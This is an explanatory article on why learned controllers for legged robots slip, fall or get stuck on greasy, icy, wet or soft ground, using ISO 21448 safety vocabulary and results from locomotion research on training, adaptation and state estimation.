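# How ground and surface conditions make learned legged robots slip and fall

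## What does it mean for the ground to trigger a fall?

The most common working legged robot is the quadruped, a four-legged machine about the size of a large dog that operators send through factories, tunnels and building sites to take readings and pictures. Legs let a robot climb stairs and step over pipes that would stop a wheeled vehicle, but they also make it depend on a few small patches of contact with the ground. Each patch has to hold for the fraction of a second that it carries the robot's weight. If one gives way, the robot can slip, fall or get stuck even when all its parts are working.

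Many of these robots now walk under a learned controller, or policy, which is a neural network that engineers train by reinforcement learning (trial and error against a numerical score), mostly in simulation. Nobody writes rules for how the network places the robot's feet, so if the robot falls on a greasy floor, there may be no broken part or faulty line of code to find. Car makers had the same problem with automated driving, and the terms they adopted are useful for robots too.

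### A vocabulary from road vehicles

That vocabulary comes from the standard ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022). It covers vehicles that behave dangerously without a fault, for instance because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly. An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with faults, such as a processor crash.

ISO defines the safety of the intended functionality, or SOTIF, as the absence of unreasonable risk due to hazards that result from functional insufficiencies. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, trace the component terms to ISO 26262. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity, harm means physical injury to people, and a risk is unreasonable when society's moral standards make it unacceptable in a given context. Because SOTIF excludes only unreasonable risk, a system can have it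 and still fail occasionally.

A functional insufficiency is a weakness in a system's specification or performance. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers specified, such as leaving out an uncommon road sign, so that the car cannot process it. A performance insufficiency is a limit of technical capability, such as a sensor with too short a range. A triggering condition is a specific condition of a scenario that sets off a system reaction which contributes to hazardous behaviour. In ISO's example, an automatic emergency brake mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway. The triggering condition is the circumstance that leads to the mistake, and the insufficiency is the brake system's inaccurate perception.

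An accident requires both a functional insufficiency and a condition that triggers it. *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF* (Conrad and Schildbach, 2024) describes a cruise control whose radar has too narrow a field of view for bends. This usually does not matter, but when there is a slower vehicle ahead on a curve, the radar detects it late, and the car brakes late and hits it. *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (Adee, 2023) uses the phrase "lead to" for how triggering conditions relate to insufficiencies, whereas in ISO's wording they activate them. ISO's verb suits robots better because ice activates a weakness that the walking controller already has.

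The standard covers series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so applying its terms to legged robots is only an analogy and does not lead to certification. The analogy seems fair because ISO lists lack of robustness to diverse environmental conditions as a typical cause of problems, and adds that such causes matter for functions that use machine learning. The standard is not meant for functions such as dynamic stability control in cars, the closest equivalent to a robot's balance, because well-trusted tests for stability control already exist. Learned walking has no tests as well established, so that reason for exclusion does not apply to it.

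*Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse* (2024), a German study of the ISO standard's terminology, points out that the standard never defines "hazardous behaviour", although it uses the term throughout. Anyone who applies the scheme to robots therefore has to state which behaviours count as hazardous. For legged robots, these are slipping, falling and getting stuck.

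### Known and unknown, hazardous and not

ISO 21448 also sorts scenarios by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour. That gives four areas, to which robot examples are easy to supply:

| Area | Known? | Hazardous? | Example for a quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | No | Dry, level concrete on which the team has tested for months |
| 2 | Yes | Yes | A frozen ramp on which the robot fell during trials |
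| 3 | No | Yes | An oily drain cover that nobody thought of testing |
| 4 | No | No | A rubber mat that nobody tested and that would cause no trouble |

The goal is to shrink areas 2 and 3, by changing the system or by discovering unknown scenarios. However, the size of an area is a poor guide to danger. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that it represents the number of scenarios, not how often they occur or how severe their outcomes are. For example, one oily plate above a busy staircase can be more dangerous than a hundred slippery spots in a fenced yard.

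Drawing on the standard, Reichenbächer and colleagues also point out that the chance of meeting a triggering condition and the chance of being where someone could get hurt are often not independent. This applies to legged robots too. Suppose a staircase is wet 1% of the time and has people on it 5% of the time. If the two were independent, the stairs would be wet with people on them 0.05% of the time. But if the stairs get wet mainly when sprinklers go off and people are leaving the building, there may be people on them for half of the wet time, which is 0.5% of all time and ten times as much.

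Adee lists three ways a scenario can be unknown. The developers may know of a triggering condition but not how the system responds to it. They may never have thought of the condition, and here Adee gives the example of self-driving Volvos whose system for detecting large animals could not detect kangaroos because of the way they move. Or they may know two conditions separately, such as a wet floor and a slope, but not what the combination does.

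Some researchers now automate the search for such cases. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes a tool that runs generated layouts in a simulator and flags a layout as area 3 if the navigation software breaks a safety constraint at any point during the run. Its examples are occlusion, clutter and narrow passages, which involve geometry and have little to do with grip. The paper also calls the whole layout the triggering condition, whereas ISO uses the term for one specific condition within a scenario. The narrower sense is more useful for falls because an engineer needs to know whether the grease, the slope or the turn caused the fall.

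### How a legged robot senses the ground and takes a step

A typical quadruped has twelve motors, three in each leg. Encoders measure the angle and speed of each joint, and an inertial unit in the body measures rotation and acceleration. This sensing of the robot's own body is called proprioception. Sensing of the surroundings is called exteroception, and it uses cameras, depth sensors and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. A blind controller uses only proprioception, so it gets information about the ground through the legs, after contact. A perceptive controller also uses exteroception, so it can adjust a step before the foot lands.

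Two pieces of software usually process the raw sensor readings before they reach the controller. One, the state estimator, computes the robot's position, speed and tilt. It commonly calculates speed from the motion of the leg joints, assuming that a foot bearing weight stays in place on the ground. That assumption fails when the foot slides.

The other piece is the elevation map, a grid around the robot that stores one estimated ground height per cell. Cells are typically a few centimetres wide. The software uses the robot's estimated position to locate each point measured by the depth sensors, then updates the height of the cell beneath that point. A perceptive controller then reads the heights around each foot. The format is compact and suits kerbs and steps, but with one height per cell it cannot represent both a floor and a table top above it. The map also does not record grip or firmness,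 so ice and dry concrete at the same level produce the same map.

A learned controller takes all this in as a list of numbers, commonly around fifty times a second. The list contains the commanded speed and turning rate, the tilt and rotation of the body, the angles and speeds of the twelve joints, and the network's own previous output, often with a short history of the same quantities. For a perceptive controller the sampled heights come on top. The output is a target angle for each joint. A much faster and simpler loop at each motor turns the target into a torque:

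torque = Kp × (target angle − measured angle) − Kd × joint speed

The constants Kp and Kd set how stiffly the joint pulls towards its target and how strongly it damps its own motion. The leg moves, the sensors record the result, and the cycle repeats. Friction is not normally an input, because no standard sensor on the robot measures it before contact. The network can infer a floor's grip only from how the joints and body have just moved.

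Unlike a learned controller, a model-based controller uses an explicit physical model of the robot and its contacts. Many times a second, it computes the contact forces that would produce the motion it needs. An engineer enters a value for friction, and the computation keeps the sideways push of each foot below the corresponding limit. If the floor is more slippery than that value allows, the robot may still slip, but the engineer can identify the number that was wrong. Conrad and Schildbach could similarly trace the insufficiency in their car's model to a tyre formula that holds only while the tyres grip. In a learned controller, the corresponding assumption comes from the range of floors in the training simulation and is spread over the network's weights, so it is harder to find, and often a fall reveals it.

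### Slip, fall and stuck

A slip occurs when a foot slides while it carries load. Most slips don't lead to a fall, because the robot regains its balance with the next step. A slip can be hazardous even without a fall if the robot lurches sideways into someone walking next to it, or towards an edge.

A robot falls when its body hits the ground or tips over. Quadrupeds for industrial inspection weigh roughly 30 to 60 kilograms. A 50-kilogram robot that tumbles down a flight of stairs three metres high releases about 1,500 joules, and a person further down may have no room to step aside. An emergency stop is of little help because a legged robot stands only as long as its motors work, and cutting their power during a stumble completes the fall.

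A robot is stuck when it stays upright but cannot go on, for example with its legs sunk in mud. Incidents with robotaxis suggest that getting stuck can also be dangerous. Koopman and Widen report that emergency services in San Francisco counted at least 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department later raised the count to 74. In many such cases, the car does not crash but stops because it cannot handle the situation safely. None of the incidents definitively led to an injury, so they are evidence of risk from delay and distraction. Another robotaxi drove into a construction zone and got stuck in wet concrete, much as a legged robot can get stuck in mud. A quadruped that halts halfway up a narrow staircase similarly blocks an escape route, and if it halts in an area with a gas leak, someone may have to go in and fetch it.

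Many falls damage only the robot. ISO counts only injury to people as harm, so under its definition these falls are hazardous behaviour without harm. UL 4600, another safety standard for autonomous vehicles, also treats property damage as a loss. A count of falls shows how often the robot behaves in a way that could injure someone, not how many injuries occur.

### From dry concrete onto a greasy plate

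Suppose a perceptive quadruped trots at one metre per second along a dry concrete corridor in a plant. At the top of a staircase, a steel plate flush with the floor covers a drain, and a leaking pump has left a film of grease on the plate. The friction coefficient (μ) is the largest ratio of sideways to normal force that a contact can carry before it slides. In this example, it is 0.8 on the concrete and 0.15 on the plate.

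Before the foot lands, the controller's inputs don't distinguish the greased plate from the concrete around it. The elevation map shows level ground, and the joint readings reflect the firm contacts of the last few steps on concrete, so the policy sends the same targets as before. When the foot comes down, the motors push it backwards to maintain speed. The greased surface provides too little friction to resist that push, and the foot slides back under load.

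The inputs change only at this point. The leg sweeps back faster than it would on a firm floor, and the body begins to tilt. The state estimator treats the loaded foot as fixed, so it attributes the fast sweep to forward travel and overestimates the robot's speed. A controller that uses this estimate may then correct an error that does not exist. Meanwhile, the next pair of feet is swinging toward the same plate. If they slide as well, the robot loses its support, rolls over and falls down the stairs toward a technician who is climbing them.

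In ISO's terms, the triggering condition is the step from dry concrete onto greasy steel at walking speed. The functional insufficiencies are that the elevation map holds no information about grip and that the policy cannot adapt its push in time once the slide has begun. Either weakness alone might do no damage, because a warning before contact or a fast enough reaction could prevent the fall. ISO calls weaknesses that become dangerous only together a multiple-point functional insufficiency. The hazardous behaviour is the slide and the fall. The possible harm is injury to the technician, which can happen only if someone is on the stairs and unable to get out of the way. No component has failed. If a broken encoder had caused the same fall, it would belong with the faults covered by ISO 26262.

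Whether the specification or the performance was at fault depends on the operating limits, meaning the stated surfaces, slopes, stairs and weather in which the robot is meant to work. If they include oily floors, the robot falls short of its specification. If the developers never considered oily metal, the specification has a gap. If the manual rules out oily floors and the operator sends the robot along the corridor anyway, ISO calls this direct misuse, which can itself be a triggering condition. Misuse is not always clear-cut, because a leaking pump can turn a permitted floor into a forbidden one overnight. Koopman and Widen argue for this reason that stated limits are not enough for an autonomous machine, which also needs a reasonably safe response when it is forced outside them on short notice. A walking robot may have only one step in which to respond.

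The grease only partly explains the fall. A robot that starts on the greasy floor may get across it, because after a few careful steps its recent joint motions reflect the poor grip, and the policy can shorten its stride and push less. The robot from the corridor arrives at full speed with a history of good grip. Its policy sets new targets every 20 milliseconds, which allows about twelve updates in the quarter of a second that a foot carries load. If the policy needs five updates to tell a slide from ordinary wobble, the body moves ten centimetres in that tenth of a second. These figures are approximate and vary between robots and gaits, but some delay is unavoidable when the slide is the first sign of the grease.

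Conrad and Schildbach make the same distinction for cars. Their motion planner is designed to operate at friction coefficients down to 0.15, so a slippery road alone can be within its limits. They list a sudden drop in friction, caused by water, ice or oil, as a triggering condition. The planner receives a new friction value every 50 milliseconds, with a margin of error, but assumes it will stay constant for the next six seconds. At the planner's top speed of 130 km/h, a car covers about 217 metres in that time. If friction falls by more than the margin within that stretch, the car may be unable to follow the planned path. This conclusion comes from desk analysis, not driving tests. A legged robot's policy that does not plan six seconds ahead has a different weakness, but both rely on friction information that may be out of date.

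Changes can also be gradual, and ISO allows for several conditions that build up over time. For example, some grease stays on the robot's feet, so its next steps on clean concrete have less grip than clean concrete normally provides. A team that tests its robot from a standing start on dry concrete one day and on greasy steel the next can record two passes and still not know what happens when the robot steps from one surface to the other.

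## How does a controller trained on simulated hard ground cope with ground it has never met?

Physics simulators that run fast enough for reinforcement learning usually treat the ground as a rigid surface with a shape and a friction coefficient. Simulating mud, snow or crumbling gravel is too slow for a method that needs millions of time steps, so a learned controller often encounters mud for the first time in the real world. Many controllers cope surprisingly well. In the classic example, *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain*, Lee, Hwangbo and colleagues (2020) trained a blind controller for the quadruped ANYmal on rigid ground only, then sent it through mud, snow and undergrowth. Later projects still build on their training method.

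### A teacher that sees the terrain and a student that does not

A blind robot needs a history of its own movements to work out what it is standing on. When Lee and colleagues trained a network on 0.4 seconds of this history by trial and error alone, the robot could not walk on a slope or cross a step, so they split the training into two stages.

The first stage produces a teacher, a policy that runs only in simulation. Besides the robot's normal readings, it receives privileged information, which is available in the simulator but which a real robot cannot measure. This includes the ground height at nine points around each foot, the friction coefficient under each foot, the contact forces and any outside force on the body. The teacher is trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that rises with speed in the commanded direction, up to 0.6 metres per second, and smaller terms for a steady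 body, high foot clearance and low torque. This stage takes about twelve hours on a desktop computer.

The second stage produces the student, which later runs on the robot. It receives the current readings and a two-second history of body readings, sampled every 20 milliseconds, and learns by imitation. The teacher's network first compresses the privileged information into a short list of numbers, called a latent vector, and then combines this with the current readings to choose an action. The student has to reproduce both the latent vector and the action, so its loss (the error that training reduces) has two parts:

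L = (ā(o, x) − a(o, H))² + (l̄(o, x) − l(H))²

Here o stands for the current readings, x for the privileged information and H for the history. The teacher's action and latent vector are ā and l̄, and the student's are a and l. The first part is the squared difference between the two actions. The second is the squared difference between the two latent vectors, which summarize the ground, and it trains the student to reconstruct from its history what the teacher receives directly. Without the second part, the student did about as well on slopes and against pushes but worse on steps.

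During this stage the student controls the simulated robot, and the teacher computes what it would have done in each situation. If the teacher controlled the robot instead, the training data would contain mostly clean walking and few of the stumbles that the student's mistakes cause.

### Keeping the terrain at the right difficulty

A beginner falls at once on a steep simulated staircase and learns little from it, while an advanced policy learns little from a flat floor. An automatic curriculum adjusts the terrain as the policy improves. A few parameters, written c, describe each terrain, such as the width and height of steps or the roughness of hills. At each moment of a simulated run, a label ν equals 1 if the robot moves in the commanded direction faster than 0.2 metres per second, about a third of its top speed. The label is 0 if the robot is slower or a failure ends the run. The traversability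 of a terrain for a policy π is the average, or expected value, of that label:

Tr(c, π) = E[ν]

The curriculum favours terrains for which Tr, the fraction of the time the robot makes progress, is from 0.5 to 0.9. It keeps a staircase on which the robot makes progress 70% of the time, and drops it as too easy once that reaches 95%. Progress is judged by speed, so a terrain on which the robot gets stuck has a low Tr even if the robot never falls.

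A particle filter, a sampling method, searches for suitable terrains. It holds ten sets of parameters for each type of terrain and runs several simulated walks with each set. Sets whose traversability often lies within the target band get more weight in the next draw, and random shifts to neighbouring values let the search continue exploring. A few earlier terrains return occasionally so that the policy does not lose old skills. Policies trained on terrains drawn evenly from the whole range had clearly lower success rates.

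Friction is not part of this search. The simulator draws it from fixed bell curves, with a mean of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1 on a special class of slippery hills, and a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on ordinary hills, steps and stairs. The minimum is 0.1, so the greasy plate in the corridor example, at 0.15, would be within the training range. But by these figures, only about one slippery hill in fifteen and one staircase in 300 are that slippery. A condition within the range can still be rare in training, especially in combination with another difficulty.

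### What the joints reveal about the ground

The student's method depends on body readings carrying information about the ground, which they do because a joint under load stops short of its target angle. With a stiffness Kp of 55 newton-metres per radian, typical of a small quadruped, a knee supporting 11 newton-metres stops 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees, short. A slide removes part of that load, which narrows this gap. On soft ground, the leg keeps extending after touchdown, and the load builds gradually as the foot sinks.

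A single reading is ambiguous, because a slope, a heavy payload or a shove can leave a joint at the same angle. How the readings change over several footsteps helps to separate these causes. Lee and colleagues compared controllers that used between 20 milliseconds and two seconds of past readings. The length of this history hardly mattered on smooth slopes but mattered a lot on steps. Under a steady sideways push of 50 newtons, the controller with the longest history strayed 35.5% less from its course than the one with the shortest.

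Friction is particularly hard to estimate. A foot that holds shows only that the floor can carry the force applied so far. If the foot presses down with 100 newtons and pushes backwards with 20, the friction coefficient must be at least 0.2. But the joint readings are the same whether it is 0.25 or 0.9, and they differ only once the foot pushes hard enough to slide.

An experiment with a wet whiteboard fits this explanation. The researchers trained a separate network, a decoder, to estimate friction from the student's internal signals. The estimate dropped as soon as the first foot began to slip, stayed low while the robot crossed the whiteboard, and rose again about two seconds after the robot returned to normal ground. This delay matches the length of the history.

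### From rigid hills to a forest

Lee and colleagues tested their trained controller in a damp forest against an existing model-based controller for the same robot. The model-based controller crossed flat, clear patches but often failed on loose branches, thick vegetation or mud, and an operator then had to reset it. The learned controller never failed in these experiments and was also faster on moss and mud. Its training had included no soft soil or plants, and nobody retuned it for the forest.

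The published comparison does not report the number of runs, so readers cannot calculate a failure rate. It also includes only one model-based controller, and others may have different weaknesses. Even so, the difference between frequent failures and none is large, and it contradicted a reasonable expectation that a policy could not handle materials missing from its simulator.

The controller probably copes because unfamiliar ground disturbs the legs in ways that also occurred in simulation, which included bumps, slippery slopes and random pushes on the body. In thick vegetation, the decoder showed a force against the direction of travel, like a backward push. When the robot carried an unfamiliar 10-kilogram load, the decoder showed a downward force. A foot that sinks into mud may similarly resemble one that steps into a hollow. The decoder shows only that the network contains this information,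 not that the policy acts on it. But if this explanation is right, the policy does not need to distinguish mud from other ground as long as it can correct the disturbances that mud causes.

### Rapid motor adaptation

A year later, *RMA* (Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) introduced a related method called rapid motor adaptation, which researchers now often use as a baseline. It uses two networks. On the A1, a quadruped weighing about 12 kilograms, a base policy computes joint targets a hundred times a second. Ten times a second, an adaptation module uses the last half second of readings and commands to produce eight numbers that summarise the current conditions, which it passes to the base policy.

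In simulation, a third network computes these eight numbers from the true friction, payload, motor strength and terrain height, and the module learns to reproduce them from the history. This works because the difference between the commanded and the actual joint movement depends on those conditions. The numbers only have to lead the base policy to a suitable action, so they do not have to identify the friction coefficient correctly.

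Kumar and colleagues tested the method in simulation on conditions slightly beyond those of training, such as friction from 0.04 to 6.0 instead of 0.05 to 4.5:

| Controller | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Base policy with the adaptation module switched off | 52.1% |
| One policy for all conditions, without adaptation | 62.4% |
| Rapid motor adaptation | 73.5% |
| Base policy with the true conditions supplied | 76.2% |

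Estimating the conditions instead of knowing them lowered the success rate by less than three percentage points. Almost a quarter of the runs failed even with perfect knowledge, so most failures in this test must have had another cause. The average is weak evidence about slippery floors, though. If the simulator drew friction evenly between 0.04 and 6.0, only about 6% of the values were below 0.4.

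Trials on real ground give more direct evidence. The researchers poured oil on a plastic sheet and wrapped the robot's feet in plastic, and the robot crossed the sheet in 90% of the runs. In one recorded run, the module's output changed after the first slip, and the robot regained its rhythm with somewhat higher torques. Outdoors, it crossed sand, mud and dirt without a failure, again with no soft ground in its training. A second team therefore got a similar result with a different robot.

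### Inside and outside the randomized range

Both methods rely on domain randomization. Each simulated run uses new random values for quantities that are uncertain on the real robot, so the policy cannot depend on any particular value. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) vary friction between 0.5 and 1.5, payload by one kilogram either way, the centre of mass by three centimetres along each axis, motor strength by 20%, and command delay by up to 20 milliseconds. Other teams include much lower friction, with ranges of 0.05 to 1.5 in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and 0.1 to 1.25 in *PACE* (2026). *PACE* describes a quadruped controller that explicitly estimates disturbances, and reports robust walking in some real conditions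 outside its training ranges.

Training on even a narrow range of friction values may help a controller cope with slippery ground. *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026) compares a policy trained at a fixed friction of 1.0 with one trained on values between 0.6 and 1.0. On a real slippery surface, the first fell in three of ten trials and the second in none, while on carpet the two were hard to tell apart. The evidence is weak because the trials were so few. If both policies were equally likely to fall, all three falls would happen to the first policy by chance about one time in ten.

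Wide randomization can make a policy overcautious. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained several policies for a 19-kilogram biped that stands on two small points, which makes it more sensitive to friction than a quadruped. One policy, trained on friction from 0.05 to 1.5 and payloads of up to 20 kilograms, crouched deeply and walked on its knees. The researchers counted this as a failure even when the robot didn't fall, so the policy's success rate was 0%. Rapid motor adaptation, trained on the same ranges, completed 95% of the ten-second test segments in simulation at a friction of 0.25. Its advantage is that it can change its behaviour with the conditions instead of using one cautious gait for all of them.

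A policy trained on a narrower friction range, from 0.4 to 1.2, completed 54% of the simulated segments at a friction coefficient of 0.25. On a real oil-coated plastic sheet, it failed all five trials. This suggests that simulated success rates don't reliably predict real ones.

The result from Wu and colleagues seems to point the other way. Their policy had trained on friction coefficients of 0.5 or more, but it climbed all 85 steps on real tile stairs with a coefficient of 0.38. The robot's built-in learned controller also climbed all 85. Three other learned controllers, which the researchers had trained with a consistent set-up for comparison, managed only 12, 18 and 24. The steps are not independent trials, so the comparison is less precise than it looks.

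Evidently, some policies do not fall as soon as friction drops below their training range. A plausible reason is that training penalises only the slips that occur. On simulated floors with a friction coefficient of at least 0.5, a gait whose sideways push reaches 0.45 times the normal force holds as well as one that stays below 0.3. On tiles with a coefficient of 0.38, only the first gait slips. An engineer therefore cannot tell from the randomized friction range alone how much grip a policy's gait needs.

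### When the estimate comes too late

Adaptation from body history also takes time. Rapid motor adaptation uses a half-second history, so when a foot has been sliding for a tenth of a second, four-fifths of that history still comes from the dry floor. The base policy updates faster and receives the current joint angles directly, so it can start to correct the movement, but it does so using an outdated summary of the ground.

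How much this matters depends on speed. Kumar and colleagues rewarded forward speed only up to 0.35 metres per second, at which the body moves 3.5 centimetres in a tenth of a second. The robot in the corridor example moves ten centimetres in the same time. Their success on the oily sheet is therefore good evidence that a robot can cross a slippery surface slowly, but weaker evidence that it can trot onto grease at speed.

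Training with sudden changes should help. In the same study, the simulator picked new random values for friction, payload and other conditions at random moments during a run, on average about every 2.5 seconds in training and every second in testing. If a simulation keeps friction constant for a whole run, the robot practices on many slippery floors but never steps onto one from a floor with good grip.

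Some events leave a robot no time to adapt. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their blind controller will walk off a cliff if someone commands it to. Rapid motor adaptation sometimes failed after sudden drops on the way down stairs, or when rocks blocked several legs at once. The first informative contact comes too late in these cases, so a longer history of sensor readings would not help.

### Policies that fit the simulator too well

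Reinforcement learning maximises a score in the simulator, so a policy can come to depend on simulator errors that raise its score. *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with Spot, a quadruped made by Boston Dynamics. On the real robot, early policies got less torque than expected, the legs swung forward more slowly and the joints overshot their targets.

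To measure the gap, the researchers gave the real and simulated robots the same commands and compared the distributions of joint positions, joint speeds and policy outputs. One of their two measures, the Wasserstein distance, is the least amount of shifting that turns one distribution into the other. Unlike comparing movements moment by moment, comparing distributions doesn't require the two robots to start in exactly the same state. A search algorithm then adjusted eight simulator parameters to bring the distributions closer together. After retraining, Spot's top speed rose from 3.8 to 5.2 metres per second. The new policy also recovered from slips on soapy plexiglass, though the researchers do not report a success rate. All eight parameters describe joint friction and motor limits, so the correction does not address errors in the simulated ground.

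Errors in simulated friction are harder to correct from body readings. Dai and colleagues tried a common method that searches for the parameter values that best reproduce a recorded movement. It worked well for a heavy payload, and a policy retrained with the result completed 96% of the simulated test segments. For friction, the search returned 0.89 when the true value was 0.25, and the retrained policy completed none of the segments. This would be expected if most of the recorded contacts held, because the slipperiness of a floor can't be determined from a foot that doesn't slip.

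Their own method replaces the simulator with a neural network that predicts the robot's next body state. They collected about 30 minutes of walking on the target surface with 20 different policies, adjusted the network to fit these data and retrained the narrow-range policy inside it. The new policy succeeded in all five trials on the oiled sheet. However, the method needs data from the dangerous surface, so it can fix a known weakness but does not protect against a surface nobody has thought of.

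A learned predictor also makes errors, which policies can exploit. A predictor trained on data from a single policy forecast steady walking for another policy that collapsed immediately in the reference simulator. Penalising the policy for entering states where the predictor was uncertain raised success at low friction from 77.6% to 93.6%. The length of the predicted runs mattered even more. When runs lasted 20 seconds instead of two, prediction errors accumulated and success dropped to 12.6%.

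Wu and colleagues address the same problem by testing policies in a second simulator before using them on a robot. A policy that depends on peculiarities of the first simulator should do worse in the second. Their test suite, RoboGauge, covers seven types of terrain and friction from 0.2 to 1.0. On every terrain except flat ground, it finds the hardest of ten difficulty levels that a policy can pass reliably. The score combines that level with measures such as speed tracking, joint limits and the margin before a foot slides.

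To check RoboGauge against a real robot, the researchers took a policy that had done well in training but badly on the robot and recorded it with motion capture on flat ground and 10-centimetre stairs. RoboGauge's average error for speed tracking was 0.056 on a normalised scale, compared with 0.088 for the training simulator. Its errors for hardware safety and quality of motion were about a third as large as the training simulator's. Ranking four policies by their RoboGauge scores gave the same order as ranking them by how well they withstood hard sideways pulls on the real robot. On the tile stairs, the second and third policies changed places.

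Four policies are a small sample, and the motion-capture check did not include slippery or soft ground. The team's own policy completed all its outdoor trials, including some on sand and ice. But RoboGauge is little help in predicting the result on sand, because none of its seven terrains gives way under a foot.

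## What makes these robots slip on ice and wet floors?

Ice and wet floors are rigid, so a simulator with rigid ground can represent them by lowering only the friction coefficient μ. The rule for when a foot starts to slide is also simple. Recovering from a slip is more difficult, because a sliding foot corrupts the measurements that the controller needs to restore the robot's balance.

### The no-slip condition

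The ground pushes back on a foot with a force that has two parts. The normal force N acts at right angles to the surface, and the tangential force T acts along it. By the definition of μ, the foot holds as long as

T / N < μ

*SlipSense* (Liu, Cheah and Chuah, 2026) uses the same condition to define the start of a slip. T combines the forward and sideways forces, as T = √(Tx² + Ty²), so braking leaves less grip for turning. With μ = 0.5 and a normal force of 100 newtons, the limit on T is 50 newtons. A foot that brakes with 40 newtons can push sideways with only 30 before it slips.

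A robot of weight W standing on a slope of angle θ presses into the surface with a force of W cos θ, and friction has to hold W sin θ. The coefficient of friction, μ, must be at least the ratio of these forces, tan θ, which is the slope's grade and doesn't depend on the robot's weight. A 38% grade therefore needs a μ of at least 0.38. *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Miki, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports that ANYmal climbed grades of up to 38% on rocky, wet ground during a mountain hike without falling.

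On flat ground, speeding up or slowing down at a rate a requires a μ of at least a/g, where g is 9.81 metres per second squared. The controller from the hike reaches 1.2 metres per second. To stop from that speed in 0.3 seconds, the robot has to slow down at 4 metres per second squared, which needs a μ of about 0.41, and it travels 18 centimetres while stopping. If μ is only 0.1, the best possible braking is about 1 metre per second squared. The stopping distance is then

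v² / (2μg) = 1.2² / (2 × 0.1 × 9.81) ≈ 0.73 metres

and the slide lasts 1.2 seconds.

A downhill slope adds to the friction a robot needs for braking. The same hard stop while walking down a 38% grade needs a μ of about 0.82, slightly more than the dry concrete in the corridor example provides. At a μ of 0.1, a robot cannot stop at all on a descent steeper than 10%, because the pull of gravity down the slope exceeds the maximum friction.

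### Measured grip and actual falls

Measured friction coefficients for a robot's rubber feet on ice, wet tile or oily steel are hard to find, and laboratories usually test on substitutes. Liu and colleagues sprayed a vinyl sheet with the lubricant WD-40 and reported a coefficient of about 0.1, compared with about 0.8 for the laboratory floor. *When to Waddle* (Gu, Oke and colleagues, 2026) gives 0.12 for a slippery polyethylene sheet and 0.45 for a rubber floor. The 0.15 used for the greased plate in the corridor example is therefore plausible, but it was not measured on greased steel.

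Even a careful measurement of friction is a poor predictor of the slope on which a robot will fall. In *Walking on Roofs*, Dettmar and Roennau (2026) used a robot arm to press the rubber foot of a Go2, a small quadruped made by Unitree, onto a roof tile with 60 newtons of force and drag it for 10 centimetres. On the flat parts of the tile, the friction coefficient averaged 1.14 over ten repetitions. In theory, a foot with that much friction should grip on slopes of up to almost 49 degrees. But when the researchers slowly tilted the test roof under a standing robot, it lost its balance at 27.6 degrees on average. When they commanded it to walk uphill at one metre per second, it often fell at 25 degrees, although the manufacturer claims it can handle slopes of up to 40. The robot ran its built-in controller, and Dettmar and Roennau do not say whether that controller is learned.

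One cause is that the formula treats the robot as a single block, while each foot has to satisfy the condition separately. For example, if a robot's centre of mass is 30 centimetres above the ground and its front and rear feet are 40 centimetres apart, the front feet carry only about 15% of the normal force when it faces uphill on a 25-degree slope. If they still take half of the tangential force, they need a μ of about 1.55, although the robot as a whole needs only 0.47. This fits the standing tests, in which a front foot always slipped before the robot lost its balance.

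Dettmar and Roennau give two further causes. The controller pushed off on the slope as it does on flat ground, and the fairly hard rubber did not absorb impacts, so the feet alternately stuck and slid. Both briefly raise the ratio of tangential force T to normal force N, an effect that a steady drag across a tile does not reproduce. The measured friction coefficient μ is therefore an upper limit, and a walking robot may be able to use much less.

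### How a slide misleads the state estimator

Once a foot slides, the state estimator starts to make errors. To calculate the body's speed from a leg, it takes the speed of the foot relative to the body and reverses the sign:

body velocity = −(foot velocity relative to the body)

The robot's estimator takes the speed at which a loaded foot moves back relative to the body as the robot's forward speed. This is correct if the foot stays in place on the floor and the body is not rotating. Suppose the robot walks at 1 metre per second and a loaded foot slides backwards over the floor at 0.5 metres per second. The foot then moves back at 1.5 metres per second relative to the body, so the estimated speed is 0.5 metres per second too high. After a tenth of a second, the estimated position is five centimetres too far forward, which is the distance the foot has slid.

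When a robot brakes, the error reverses, and leg readings alone underestimate its speed. If it locks its legs at 1.2 metres per second on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.1, the readings immediately give a speed of zero, while the robot slides another 73 centimetres.

Practical estimators reduce these errors by combining the leg readings with the acceleration from the inertial unit. *Adaptive Invariant Extended Kalman Filter for Legged Robot State Estimation* (2025) describes an established method of this kind as vulnerable to slipping, because it still assumes that a foot in contact is static. A later version of that method compares each foot's reading with a prediction and discards the reading if the difference is too large to be ordinary noise. This should work best when only one foot slides. If all the loaded feet slide together, their readings match, and only the inertial unit's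 data differ. *STEP* (2022) presents an estimator that avoids assuming static feet by calculating each foot's speed instead of setting it to zero.

The speed estimate can recover at the next firm foothold, but the position error remains. *Legged Robot State Estimation in Slippery Environments Using Invariant Extended Kalman Filter* (2021) reports a test of another estimator in which the estimated position shifted after a slip but did not keep drifting. Joint and inertial sensors do not measure position, so they cannot correct the shift. This hardly matters for a blind robot, but in a perceptive robot's elevation map, a five-centimetre shift can move the edge of a step by a cell or more.

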